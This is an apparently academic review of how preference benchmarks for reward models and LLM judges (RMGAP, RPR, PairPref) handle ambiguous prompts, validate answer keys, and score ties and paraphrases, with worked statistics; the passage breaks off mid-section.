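Requests rarely have two distinct meanings, but they often lack information. Three language models all judged that 1,881 of the requests, or 53%, needed more context. An open-ended request doesn't always produce an ambiguous item, since one summary of mRNA research may be accurate and the other full of mistakes. The item is ambiguous when the responses are equally good and differ in ways the request doesn't address.

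The researchers supplied context as answers to follow-up questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might state that the user has hypertension. Evaluators then compared responses with and without this context. In one condition, the responses stayed the same and only the evaluators received the context, so any change came from how they judged.

With context, agreement among judge models rose by 8 to 11 percentage points across three pairs of tested models. Among people it rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement here is the average share of evaluators who matched the majority verdict on each item. For groups of three people, it was 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 75% with it. Three people choosing at random would score between 63% and 75%, depending on how often they declared a tie, so even with context the human evaluators agreed little more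 than they would by chance.

One likely reason is that the responses were written for the request without the added context, so both may serve a person with hypertension equally well or badly. Agreement was higher, at 79% to 82%, when the two responses differed in how many of the user's stated requirements they met. Malaviya and colleagues label these figures as human, but the baseline printed with them is for the judge models, so it is unclear which group the figures describe. Either way, added context is most useful when the responses differ in how well they meet it.

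Context can even increase the number of ties in human judgments. When the tested models also received the context and adapted their responses to it, the human majority called 14% to 20% of comparisons a tie, up from 4% to 11% in the standard test. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people have no clear preference when both responses meet the user's needs. The judge models called a tie in only about 0.2% of comparisons, down from 6% to 8%.

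A judge model's clear verdict is poor evidence that an item has one right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge model picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people's preferences diverged, and in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed.

The context can also reverse the overall result. Without it, the judge models preferred Gemini-1.5-Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. With it, they preferred GPT-4o by 54% to 46%, although the responses had not changed. People favored Gemini by about 10 points in both conditions. A ranking based on underspecified requests may depend partly on what the judges assume about the user.

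### Choosing items by model disagreement

A designer with a large pool of responses may want to keep only the comparisons that separate models. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, selected comparisons on which two reward models disagreed most. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the difference between its scores for two responses. If these differences are $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the two models, the method selects the comparisons with the largest value of

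$$|d_A - d_B|.$$

One study compared ten reward models using 1,000 prompts with five responses each. It made ten comparisons for each pair of models, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which response was better, and a reward model earned credit when it agreed with Claude's choice and the other model did not.

The method tends to exclude ambiguous items whose two responses are nearly interchangeable, because $d_A$ and $d_B$ are close to zero when both models give the responses similar scores. But it can select items on which people have strong and opposite preferences. If one model favors the long response by 0.4 and the other favors the short one by 0.4, the discrepancy is 0.8. Neither model is necessarily wrong, because the prompt may not indicate a length.

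One of the printed examples, which asks what will happen if one lemming jumps off a cliff, seems to leave both responses acceptable. Both explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, mention the 1958 Disney film that spread it and note that a lemming might survive a short fall. A reward model in the Skywork series preferred the shorter response, and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues treat the reward model's choice as a bias toward short answers "even when a deeper explanation is needed", but nothing in the question shows that the user needs one. Claude's instructions required it to choose one of the two responses, so it couldn't declare a tie.

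Other evidence suggests that most of the selected comparisons have a clear winner. On 200 of them, three judge models agreed with one another 94.5% to 96% of the time, and each matched the majority vote of three researchers 92.5% to 94.5% of the time. If a share $t$ of the comparisons were toss-ups and the judges chose independently at random on those, two judges would agree on $1 - t/2$ of all the comparisons, so 95% agreement would imply that about 10% were toss-ups.

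The true share could be higher, because the judges may not be independent. Judges who all prefer detail would agree about the lemming responses even though the question doesn't make either one the right answer. The majority vote also hides how often the three researchers disagreed with each other.

Four of the ten reward models also appear in RMGAP, where two of them rank very differently. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and its Llama-3.1-8B counterpart are the two best scalar reward models in RMGAP, with pairwise accuracies of 70.0% and 68.0%. In the competition they ranked seventh and tenth of ten, agreeing with Claude on only 37.6% and 24.9% of their comparisons. Scores this far below 50% reflect a consistent difference from Claude, which could be a fault in the reward models or a difference in default taste. Default taste matters more when the prompts contain no information about the user.

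In a contrastive benchmark, disagreement between models is more informative once the designer has checked that the context determines which response is right. A large disagreement then probably means that one model misread the prompt. Without that check, selecting items on which models disagree risks raising the share of ambiguous items, which would lower the highest achievable score and make the benchmark look harder.

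### Removing ambiguous items or accepting several answers

Zhang and colleagues argue that general tests scored by judge models should use only items on which people largely agree. They examined the 50 prompts that a specially trained reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark based on real user requests. In 21 of them, some responses complied with the request and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred compliance. Another eight were underspecified. In six of those, a model asked for clarification, and that response lost in five. The sample is small, but a model shouldn't lose points for asking a sensible question just because the scoring requires a winner.

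Removing prompts that leave more than one response acceptable makes errors easier to interpret, but it also makes the benchmark less like ordinary use. Keeping only pairs without diverging preferences would discard a large part of both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including many disagreements about length, format and taste, which a contrastive benchmark is meant to test. Adding context to the prompt to show which response is preferred keeps these differences in the benchmark, but the more plainly the prompt states the preference, the easier it is to pick the right response by matching words.

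The alternative is to keep the ambiguous items and score them differently. Researchers who study rating indeterminacy, in which a rater could defend more than one rating, ask raters for every rating they consider reasonable. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a 2025 test of reward models, uses questions with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores all the correct answers above the wrong ones and the score differences among correct answers are no larger than the gap between correct and wrong answers.

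A reward model's performance on these questions can vary even when every comparison in its training data has a winner. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of their selected comparisons, and its Ties score rose from 57.0% to 64.1%, the largest gain in any category. The result comes from one model, so it is only weak evidence that training on contested pairs helps a reward model give equally good answers similar scores.

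Accepting several answers works well for the rainbow question because "red" and "blue" satisfy the same user. The two PostgreSQL responses aren't interchangeable. Someone who wants to practice commands isn't helped by a description of a robust server, so accepting both responses would hide that either choice fails some users. For an item like this, a designer could add a response that asks what the user wants, or compare the scorer's probabilities with the share of people who choose each response.

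Accepting more answers also makes a lucky guess more likely. If two of four responses count as correct, a random choice is right half the time. Someone still has to decide which responses are acceptable, and that can be as debatable as choosing the best one.

In PairPref, Lu and colleagues accept two replies when the user should set the preference aside but only one when the preference applies. In the noodle-restaurant item, they accept either the medium hot pot or the mild soup, because both choices reflect the need for a milder dish.

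Pairing the situations limits how much a careless model benefits when more than one reply is acceptable. A model earns credit only if it chooses correctly in both situations, so one that always picks a mild dish never succeeds. A model choosing at random succeeds on $\tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 12.5\%$ of pairs, compared with 6.25% if each situation had one correct reply. The eight tested models succeeded on 23.6% to 66.4%.

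## Checking that only one response is right

A designer can test an answer key by asking people who haven't seen it to choose a response for each prompt. If nearly all of them pick the intended one, a model that picks another has probably made a mistake. RMGAP, RPR and PairPref combine automatic filters with some human checking. RPR and PairPref also report how often people agreed with the key, but only for small samples, and most of PairPref's sample differs from the items the models answered.

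### How each benchmark checks its items

In RMGAP, two language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next-80B, review every item. If they disagree on whether it passes, GPT-5.1 decides. The two reviewers first score each of the four responses for quality, and the whole set for variety of style and similarity of meaning. Once the prompts are written, the reviewers rate each one on how clear it is, how likely it is to elicit the intended response's content, and how effectively it favors that response. The four prompts must average at least 7 out of 10 on each of these three ratings. Zhou and Li also inspected a random 20% of the 1,097 items by hand (about 219), but they don't report an agreement rate.

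RPR's filter is stricter. GPT-4 Turbo, which had also written the samples, checked each one against five requirements:

- the request is complete and realistic
- one response is clearly better under its own criterion
- the other response is clearly better under the other criterion
- a fair number of people might hold each criterion
- both responses are of high quality

The model had to reason about each requirement before deciding whether the sample met it, and reject any sample that failed one. It was told that most samples were invalid and that it should reject doubtful ones. Even so, samples for about 32,000 of the 42,000 requests passed, so either the warning had little effect or the samples were better than it implied. The scenarios went through a similar filter, which required them to be realistic and to make the intended response clearly better.

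Pitis and colleagues then did the blind human check themselves, choosing between responses shown in random order.

Besides the context-free screening, a program checks the form of PairPref's items, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reviews them and checks whether each reply fits its role. Lu and colleagues note that passing the filter doesn't mean an item is correct. Two annotators separately judged 200 pairs of situations, 107 of which the researchers had revised beforehand.

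| Benchmark | Rule for passing model review | Human check | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMGAP | Average of at least 7 across four prompts | Inspection of 20% of items | Not reported |
| RPR | Every requirement met | 100 blind choices per version | 97% for criteria, 95% for scenarios |
| PairPref | Passing verdict on a list of checks | Two annotators on 200 pairs | Both confirmed the key's direction in 90% of pairs |

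### How an average hides a failed prompt

RMGAP can accept a failed prompt because it averages the scores. For example, scores of 9, 9, 9 and 3 for favoring the intended response average 7.5, which is enough to pass, even though a 3 means the prompt creates little or no preference for that response.

A prompt can pass even with the lowest possible score, since 9, 9, 9 and 1 average exactly 7. Scores of 10, 6, 6 and 6 also average 7, although three of those prompts favor their responses only moderately. The check on response quality also uses an average, so a poor response can pass alongside three excellent ones, and readers might then reject it even under its own prompt.

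Good prompts can't make up for a bad one, because the benchmark scores a model on each prompt separately. Suppose every item contained one prompt that gave no reason to prefer any of the four responses. A perfect judge would get the other three prompts right and guess on that one, for an expected best-of-N accuracy of

$$\frac{3 + \tfrac{1}{4}}{4} = 81\%.$$

The real loss is probably much smaller, but estimating it would require the scores of individual prompts.

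Zhou and Li could fix this by requiring the lowest of the four scores to be at least 7. The reviewers already produce these scores, so the change would need no extra reviews, but it would reject more items. If each prompt had an independent 90% chance of passing, all four would pass only 66% of the time. A designer could recover many of the rejected items by rewriting the one prompt that failed.

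### Showing reviewers the answer

RMGAP's instructions to reviewers list each prompt next to the response it should favor, and reviewers rate how effectively the prompt favors that response. A reviewer who finds features connecting the two can give a high score without noticing that another response fits equally well. In the armed-robbery item, a reviewer who knows that the terse legal response is the target will see that the prompt asks for a definition in legal terminology. A reviewer who didn't know the target would have to choose between two formal responses and might hesitate.

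The GPT-5.1 adjudicator does little to solve this problem. An item passes if two of the three models approve it. If each model wrongly approved 20% of faulty items and their mistakes were independent, only about 10% of faulty items would pass. But all three receive the same instructions and the same key, so they are likely to overlook the same rival response.

RPR's filter also reveals the intended response, but the reviewer has to compare the two responses to judge whether the intended one is clearly better. The human check is the only one that hides which response is intended.

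Experiments suggest that visible labels can affect judge models' verdicts. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on entity alignment, the task of matching entries in different databases that refer to the same thing. Visible labels shifted the judges' scores by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. With one of the two sets of instructions, the shifts were larger for more capable judges, although these judges may just have been better at noticing wrong labels. The scores did not consistently move toward the label, so the experiment is stronger evidence that labels influence judges than that judges agree with them.

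Labels may affect a judge model's choice even when they carry no useful information. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), judge models compared two summaries, one labeled as coming from a language model and the other from traditional machine learning. The judges should have ignored these labels. Mistral ranked the summary with the language-model label higher in all 1,000 cases, and Gemma did so in 960. Qwen2.5-7B mostly ranked the other summary higher. If the labels always appeared in the same order, a preference for one position could explain part of this result.

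A review can also be only partly blind. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which compares how leading language models respond, six judge models did not see which model wrote each response, but they did see a statement of what each item was meant to test. In a contrastive benchmark, a note such as "tests whether the model notices a preference for brevity" would give away the answer. A blind reader should therefore not see the style profile, the original criterion or any other description of the item's purpose.

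Human inspection has a similar limitation if the inspector can see the key. Looking over the items and finding them reasonable doesn't give an estimate of how often people would disagree with the key. If Zhou and Li had instead chosen responses without seeing the key, for one prompt in each of the 219 items, and matched the key every time, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that people would disagree with it on less than about 1.4% of prompts.

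Reviewers who read items one at a time can also miss a fault that only shows up across the dataset. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) considers a label for public comments on proposed regulations. The label counted a comment as successful if an agency reported a change in any response matched to that comment. Comments with more matched responses therefore had more chances to succeed, and the number of responses alone scored 0.695 at predicting the label. It scored 0.589 at predicting a replacement label based on a majority vote.

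Someone reading these comments one at a time could have found every label consistent with the rule. Similarly, someone checking contrastive prompts might approve every item without noticing that the intended response usually shares the most words with its prompt. A baseline that always picks the response with the most word overlap would reveal the pattern.

### What 97 out of 100 can establish

RPR's human check hides the key, but 100 choices leave a wide margin of error. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

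$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With $\hat p = 0.97$ and $n = 100$, the interval runs from 91.5% to 99.0%. For the scenarios, where agreement was 95%, it runs from 88.8% to 97.8%.

Pitis and colleagues report a range of 93.7% to 100% for agreement with the key on the criteria. Their figures match a simpler formula that works poorly near 100%. The upper limit can't be right, because people disagreed with the key three times in the sample, which couldn't happen if the true rate were 100%.

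There could be more ambiguous samples than disagreements. The judges had to choose one of two responses, so they would match the key on about half of the ambiguous samples by luck. If they always agreed with the key on the other samples, an observed agreement rate of 97% would mean that 6% of the samples were ambiguous, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 17%. An "either" option would have separated lucky guesses from clear choices.

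A small sample also makes it hard to interpret the best model scores. The Mistral model trained on RPR agreed with the key on 98.5% of the criteria, slightly more often than people did. It may have made fewer mistakes than the human judges, or it may have learned quirks of the key that people don't share. The interval for human agreement includes 98.5%, so the difference could also be due to chance. Estimating a rate near 97% to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,100 judgments, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 280.

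### Agreement between annotators

PairPref's agreement rate of 99.25% looks like stronger evidence than RPR's 97%, but it measures something else. The two annotators agreed with each other on 397 of 400 situations about whether the remembered preference should apply. Lu and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator used each answer. Chance agreement was about 50% because the preference applied in about half the situations, so

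$$\kappa = \frac{0.9925 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.985.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators therefore had almost no difficulty deciding when a preference should apply.

Choosing a reply was harder. The annotators marked every reply they considered acceptable. They agreed on 87.72% of these individual judgments, with a kappa of 0.728, but chose exactly the same set of replies in only 62.0% of situations. Each situation has four replies, so if agreement on each reply were independent, the sets would match about 59% of the time.

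Some of these disagreements don't affect the answer key. For example, when the user shares a bowl with someone who has hiccups, one annotator might accept only the mild soup and another might also accept the medium hot pot. Both would still reject the hottest dish, so the key's basic distinction would hold.

Other results show problems with the replies. Both annotators rejected the preference-following reply in 165 of the 200 situations that called for setting the preference aside. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 of all 400 situations, and both found none in 20, but a multiple-choice benchmark still needs a right answer for each of these.

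Two annotators can also agree with each other but contradict the key. In 180 of the 200 pairs, both applied the preference in the situation the key intended and set it aside in the other. In another 16 pairs, both did the reverse. These 16 pairs raise the agreement between annotators, but the key is wrong for them.

The annotators confirmed the key for all 93 unchanged pairs, so every pair without joint support was among the 107 that the researchers had revised. This is reassuring about the original collection, although the unchanged pairs may have been the ones that needed no improvement. The models answered the original versions of all the items, so neither the 99.25% nor the 90% directly validates the key used to score them.

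High agreement can also mean only that both annotators approved nearly everything. When they judged whether the requests were natural and answerable, they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. One annotator rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap. The rejected items matter most for validation, so a designer should publish how many items each annotator rejected as well as the overall agreement rate.

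### Paraphrases need their own check

RMGAP adds two paraphrases to each prompt to test whether models give the same ranking when a user words the request differently. Paraphrases make up two-thirds of the benchmark's prompts (8,776 of 13,164). They go through a similarity filter, but the model reviewers score only the original tailored prompts.

The filter uses an embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It compares two lists $a$ and $b$ by their cosine similarity:

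$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhou and Li accept a paraphrase if its similarity to the original is at least 0.70.

They used the same embedding model and threshold to remove near-duplicates from the initial prompts, where a similarity of 0.70 was enough to treat two requests as versions of each other. But the four tailored prompts in an item are all about the same topic, so some pairs of them may also reach 0.70. If so, the filter can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from a prompt that favors a different response.

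Zhou and Li could check how often this happens by comparing the tailored prompts within each item. Each item has six pairs of prompts, and the whole benchmark has 6,582, few enough to compare quickly with an embedding model.

A stricter filter could require each paraphrase to be closer to its own original than to the other three prompts. That would catch large changes in meaning but could still miss small ones. For example, replacing "just the basics" with "all the basics" changes the length the user wants but leaves most of the sentence the same.

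A paraphrase can remove a clue about which response is right. In the armed-robbery item, the prompt for the short casual response opens with "Hey, could you explain", which one paraphrase replaces with "Please describe". The paraphrase still asks for plain language and "just the basic idea", so the same response is probably still the best choice. But the casual greeting was also evidence that the user would like a casual answer. A model may reasonably become less sure without it, and if the model then reorders the responses, its ranking consistency falls.

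A paraphrase can also add a clue. The prompt for the long formal response asks about the crime's "constituent elements" and "legal sanctions". Both paraphrases change these to "essential elements" and "penalties", and the intended response contains both new terms. This makes the right response easier to identify by word matching alone than it is with the original prompt.

The answer key may still be right after either change. But to find out whether readers prefer the same response when a prompt is paraphrased, a designer has to ask them to choose a response to the paraphrased prompt.

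### A stronger procedure

Medical examinations have a similar problem with one-best-answer questions, in which several options may be partly right but only one is best. A common rule for writing these questions is that a knowledgeable reader should be able to answer with the options covered, so the question must contain enough information to determine the answer.

A contrastive prompt can pass a looser version of this test. A reader who sees only the teenagers' workshop prompt can predict an informal explanation with examples, though not its exact content. For the legal definition, a reader would predict formal language but might not predict that the response should be two sentences rather than a paragraph. If readers can't predict the feature that separates the intended response from its closest alternative, the prompt probably needs more detail.

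The following procedure combines the strongest parts of the existing checks with this idea. It is a synthesis, and none of the three benchmarks uses it in full:

1. Show a reader one prompt without the responses, and ask what a good answer would be like.
2. Show the same reader all the candidate responses in random order. Hide the key, the item's purpose and its other prompts.
3. Ask the reader to choose one response or to answer "several" or "none". After "several", ask which ones.
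4. Collect answers from several readers for every prompt and every paraphrase, and never give one reader two prompts from the same item.
5. Accept a prompt only if enough readers choose the intended response. Each prompt has to pass alone, whatever the results for the others.
6. Rewrite any prompt that fails and test it on new readers. Drop the item if a prompt still fails after a fixed number of attempts.
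7. Test a random sample of the accepted prompts on people who took no part in the earlier steps, and publish how often they choose the intended response.

Readers should see only one prompt per item because they could otherwise work out that each prompt goes with a different response. Someone who has matched three prompts to three responses can then match the fourth by elimination, even if that prompt is too vague to identify a response by itself. The model being tested doesn't get this help if it sees each prompt separately.

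The answers also help the designer repair a failed prompt. If many readers answer "several", the prompt needs a detail that only the intended response satisfies. If many answer "none", the prompt may ask for something that no response contains, like the comparison of penalties across jurisdictions in the armed-robbery item. If most readers choose the same unintended response, the answer key may be wrong. A benchmark that only claims to test ranking could also ask readers who answer "none" which response comes closest.

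The number of readers affects how many bad prompts get through. Suppose half of all readers would choose the intended response and half would choose a rival. The table shows how often such a prompt would pass, compared with a clear prompt for which 95% of readers would choose the intended response:

| Rule | Evenly split prompt passes | Clear prompt passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 readers | 19% | 98% |
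| 8 of 9 readers | 2% | 93% |

Retesting gives a bad prompt more chances to pass by luck. With five readers, an evenly split prompt would pass at least one of three attempts 46% of the time if the rewriting didn't improve it. The original votes also overstate how often people agree with the key, because prompts with lucky votes are more likely to be accepted. To avoid this bias, the designer needs new readers for the final sample.

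The procedure would be expensive for a large benchmark. With five readers per prompt, RMGAP's 13,164 prompts would require 65,820 choices, each made after reading four responses. PairPref's 2,454 situations would require 12,270. A designer with a limited budget could thoroughly test a smaller set of items, since several hundred reliable items may be more useful than thousands of uncertain ones.

Model reviewers can reduce the amount of human checking if the designer hides the answer key from them as well. RMGAP's reviewers could choose the best response for each prompt instead of rating how well the prompt favors a known target. But the designer should use their choices only to flag doubtful prompts for human readers, not to remove prompts. If a designer dropped every prompt that models got wrong, the benchmark would lose many of the cases in which models misunderstand a clear preference.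 Models may also choose a winner when people would say that several responses are right, as Zhang and colleagues found with pairs on which human preferences diverged.

Human readers need relevant knowledge too. Most adults can judge which explanation suits a group of teenagers, but a lawyer can better judge which definition belongs in a legal document. For specialized prompts, the designer should recruit people who resemble the user in the scenario and report their results separately.

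The benchmark's human ceiling is the agreement rate from the final sample, or how often people who can't see the key choose the same response. It makes a model's score easier to interpret and, unlike the earlier ceiling formula, doesn't require guessing the share of ambiguous items. For example, RMGAP's best model has a best-of-N accuracy of about 49%. If people reached 95% on the same prompts, most of the model's shortfall from 100% would come from its own errors, but if they reached only 60%, the prompts and the key would account for much of it.

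## How scoring rules and construction choices change what the benchmark measures

A model's score on a preference benchmark depends on how researchers collect and count its answers as well as on its ability to judge responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model, reaches 66.8% pairwise accuracy on RMGAP when researchers score each response by the log-probability the model assigns to the word "YES", but 43.8% when the model rates each response from 1 to 10. The model, prompts and answer key are the same in both cases.

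### Three measures

Zhou and Li report three measures on RMGAP. Let $R(x,y)$ be the score that a model gives response $y$ under prompt $x$, let $y^*$ be the intended response, and let $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-way comparisons that the intended response wins:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\,[R(x_i,y_i^*) > R(x_i,y_i')].$$

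Each prompt has one intended response and three rivals, so the 13,164 prompts produce $N = 39{,}492$ comparisons.

Best-of-N accuracy gives credit for a prompt only if the intended response beats all three rivals:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{3}\mathbb{I}\,[R(x_i,y_i^*) > R(x_i,y_{i,j}')], \qquad M = 13{,}164.$$

Ranking consistency ignores the answer key. It compares the rankings $\pi$ that a model produces under the three wordings of a prompt, and counts the groups in which all three rankings are identical:

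$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\mathbb{I}\,[\pi_g(p_1)=\pi_g(p_2)=\pi_g(p_3)], \qquad G = 4{,}388.$$

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of 15 models, since they tried several ways of getting scores from the general models. These are the results for seven of them:

| Scorer | Pairwise | Best-of-N | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (scalar reward model) | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
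| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "YES" | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

Skywork has the highest pairwise accuracy of all 24, and Qwen3-235B has the highest best-of-N accuracy, but Qwen's lead of 0.11 points is too small to be meaningful. The lead also depends on how the results are averaged. Zhou and Li give the four subject areas equal weight, although chat has 397 items and safety only 222. Weighting every item equally puts Skywork ahead on best-of-N accuracy, 50.1% to 49.8%.

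RM-Mistral-7B's low score on RMGAP may come from a technical fault. It scores at chance in all four subject areas, while the other seven scalar reward models have pairwise accuracies of 62% to 70%. Yet it picked the intended response in 74.9% of RPR's scenarios before Pitis and colleagues trained it further. RMGAP's style differences may be harder for this model to judge, but an error in loading or prompting it could also produce chance results.

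### From pairwise to best-of-N accuracy

If a model won each comparison 70% of the time and the three comparisons were independent, it would win all three $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of the time. Skywork wins all three 49% of the time. The comparisons aren't independent, because all three use the same score for the intended response, and when that score is high, the response tends to beat every rival. For the same reason, a scorer that assigns random numbers puts the intended response first 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% that three coin tosses would give.

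The Bradley-Terry model makes this easy to calculate. A response that beats each rival 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3 against each of them. When the model extends to a choice among four, the chance of coming first is

$$\frac{7}{7+3+3+3} = 43.75\%.$$

Differences in difficulty between prompts can explain the rest. Suppose a model wins 90% of comparisons on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, for an average of 70%. Its chance of ranking the intended response first is $9/12 = 75\%$ on the easy prompts and 25% on the hard ones, or 50% overall. This is close to Skywork's result, though other mixtures of easy and hard prompts would fit too.

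Pairwise accuracy alone is a weak indicator of how often a model makes the right choice among four responses. A pairwise accuracy of 70% means that the intended response beats an average of 2.1 of the three alternatives, which is compatible with a best-of-N accuracy anywhere from 10%, where the intended response usually comes second, to 70%, where it comes either first or last.

The choice of measure matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and a reward model selects one to show the user. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) proposed testing reward models this way, with lists in which one response should beat at least two others. On their harmlessness test, the reward model ArmoRM and the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same pairwise accuracy (66.3% and 66.1%), but their best-of-N accuracies are 49.7% and 29.9%. The two measures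 use different sets of comparisons, so the gap may not come entirely from how each model's errors cluster.

### When a tie counts as an error

RMGAP counts ties as errors. This rule hardly affects scalar reward models, but it greatly affects judge models that rate each response with a whole number from 1 to 10, since several good responses may all receive an 8.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the effect most clearly. With whole-number ratings, its pairwise accuracy is 30.00% and its best-of-N accuracy is 9.59%, both far below chance. A model that couldn't identify the intended response would prefer the wrong response as often as the right one, so 30% correct would imply 30% incorrect and 40% ties. When it has to rank all four responses, which rules out ties, it scores 50.08% and 24.88%, both close to chance. Ties are therefore a much more likely explanation for the low scores than a tendency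 to prefer the wrong response.

Another rule has a program record a 5 if it can't find a number in the model's output after three attempts. This adds noise, because the 5 can create a tie or move a response up or down the ranking for reasons unrelated to its text.

A benchmark can instead give half a point for a tie in pairwise accuracy, and $1/k$ of a point in best-of-N accuracy when the intended response is one of $k$ responses that share the top score. Breaking ties at random, as Pitis and colleagues did for GPT-4 Turbo, gives the same credit on average. A judge that ties half of the comparisons and gets the rest right would score about 75% under their rule but 50% under RMGAP's.

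Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 74.5% on RPR's scenarios, while its successor scored 30.00% on RMGAP. For RPR, Pitis and colleagues used averaged ratings, which rarely tie. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, but some of the gap probably comes from how the researchers turned ratings into scores.

Which rule is better depends on the purpose. If a system has to show the user one response, a tie leaves it with an even chance of picking the better one, so half credit describes its performance accurately. If the aim is to test whether the scorer can tell the responses apart, a tie is a failure. A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting the share of ties separately.

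Ties may also explain a finding about subject areas. Zhou and Li report that general models used as judges do much worse on writing than on chat, and suggest that long texts distract them. The size of the drop depends on the scoring method:

| Scorer | Chat | Writing | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 69.6% | 64.9% | 4.7 |
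| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating from 1 to 10 | 59.3% | 43.0% | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 72.2% | 65.6% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, rating from 1 to 10 | 63.6% | 51.2% | 12.4 |

The general models lose about as much as the scalar reward model when they rank the responses. They lose much more when they rate responses one at a time, as one would expect if they give most pieces of creative writing similar ratings. Long texts may still cause some difficulty, because Qwen2.5-7B loses 8.5 points with the "YES" method, which should produce few ties.

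### What the judge reads and what it looks for

A scoring method can also ignore most of the response. In one method that Zhou and Li tested, called EndoRM, the score is a sum of the log-probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of the response. The weight on each token is 0.93 times the weight on the one before it. The share of the total weight on the first $n$ tokens of a long response is

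$$1 - 0.93^{\,n},$$

which is 97% for $n = 50$. RMGAP's safety responses average 412 tokens, so this method scores them almost entirely on their openings.

Qwen2.5-7B still reaches 68.9% pairwise accuracy on safety items with EndoRM, slightly above its 67.9% with the "YES" method, which uses the whole response. The opening is informative in the armed-robbery item, where one response starts with "Armed robbery, you know, is basically" and another with "Armed robbery constitutes a serious criminal offense". A scorer can match the tone of these phrases to that of the prompt without checking whether the explanation covers what the user asked for. The result supports the earlier concern that a scorer can do well on RMGAP by using surface cues.

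RMGAP gives the general models that rate or rank responses written instructions to judge whether a response addresses the query "directly and comprehensively" and whether its information is accurate and useful. The instructions don't cover the user's preferences, the intended audience or the style. A judge can infer these from the query, but the word "comprehensively" can bias it toward longer responses. For the user who needs a short legal definition, a judge that follows the instructions literally may choose the long formal response.

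In RPR, Pitis and colleagues instruct the judge to rate the response on the stated criterion, "ignoring other aspects of the answer (such as overall quality)". RPR therefore tests whether a model can apply a preference when told to do so, while RMGAP tests whether it does so without being told. A low score on RMGAP could mean that the judge didn't detect the user's preference, or that it did but gave more weight to completeness.

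Adding one sentence about the user's needs to RMGAP's instructions would help separate these explanations. A sharp rise in scores would mean the original instructions were part of the problem. The comparison between general models and scalar reward models might also change, since scalar models receive no such instructions.

### Consistency across paraphrases

Ranking consistency requires a model to put all four responses in the same order three times, but the prompt determines only which response should come first. If the prompt is for a teenagers' workshop, the long casual explanation should come first. The prompt gives little reason to rank the terse legal definition above or below the long legal analysis, so a change in their order does the user no harm.

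Four responses have 24 possible orders, and three random rankings all match with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{24}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{576} \approx 0.17\%.$$

A judge that always puts the intended response first but ranks the other three at random would have a best-of-N accuracy of 100%. Its consistency would be $1/36$, or 2.8%, because the other three responses have six possible orders. A scorer that ignores the prompt has perfect consistency but a best-of-N accuracy of 25%.

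Position bias may be another cause of the low consistency of models that rank all four responses, which Zhou and Li attribute to the number of possible orders and the models' sensitivity to wording. They shuffle the responses each time to reduce this bias, so two wordings of a prompt usually come with the responses in different positions. A model that favors whichever response appears first will then look sensitive to the wording. Response order doesn't affect scalar reward models, because they score each response separately. One could measure the effect by giving a model the same wording three times with different shuffles.

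Ties can also raise a judge's consistency. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far less accurate when it rates responses than when it ranks them, yet four times as consistent. A judge that rated every response 8 would never win a comparison, but it would be perfectly consistent if a program left the ties in place or always broke them in the same order.

A better match for the purpose would be agreement on first place:

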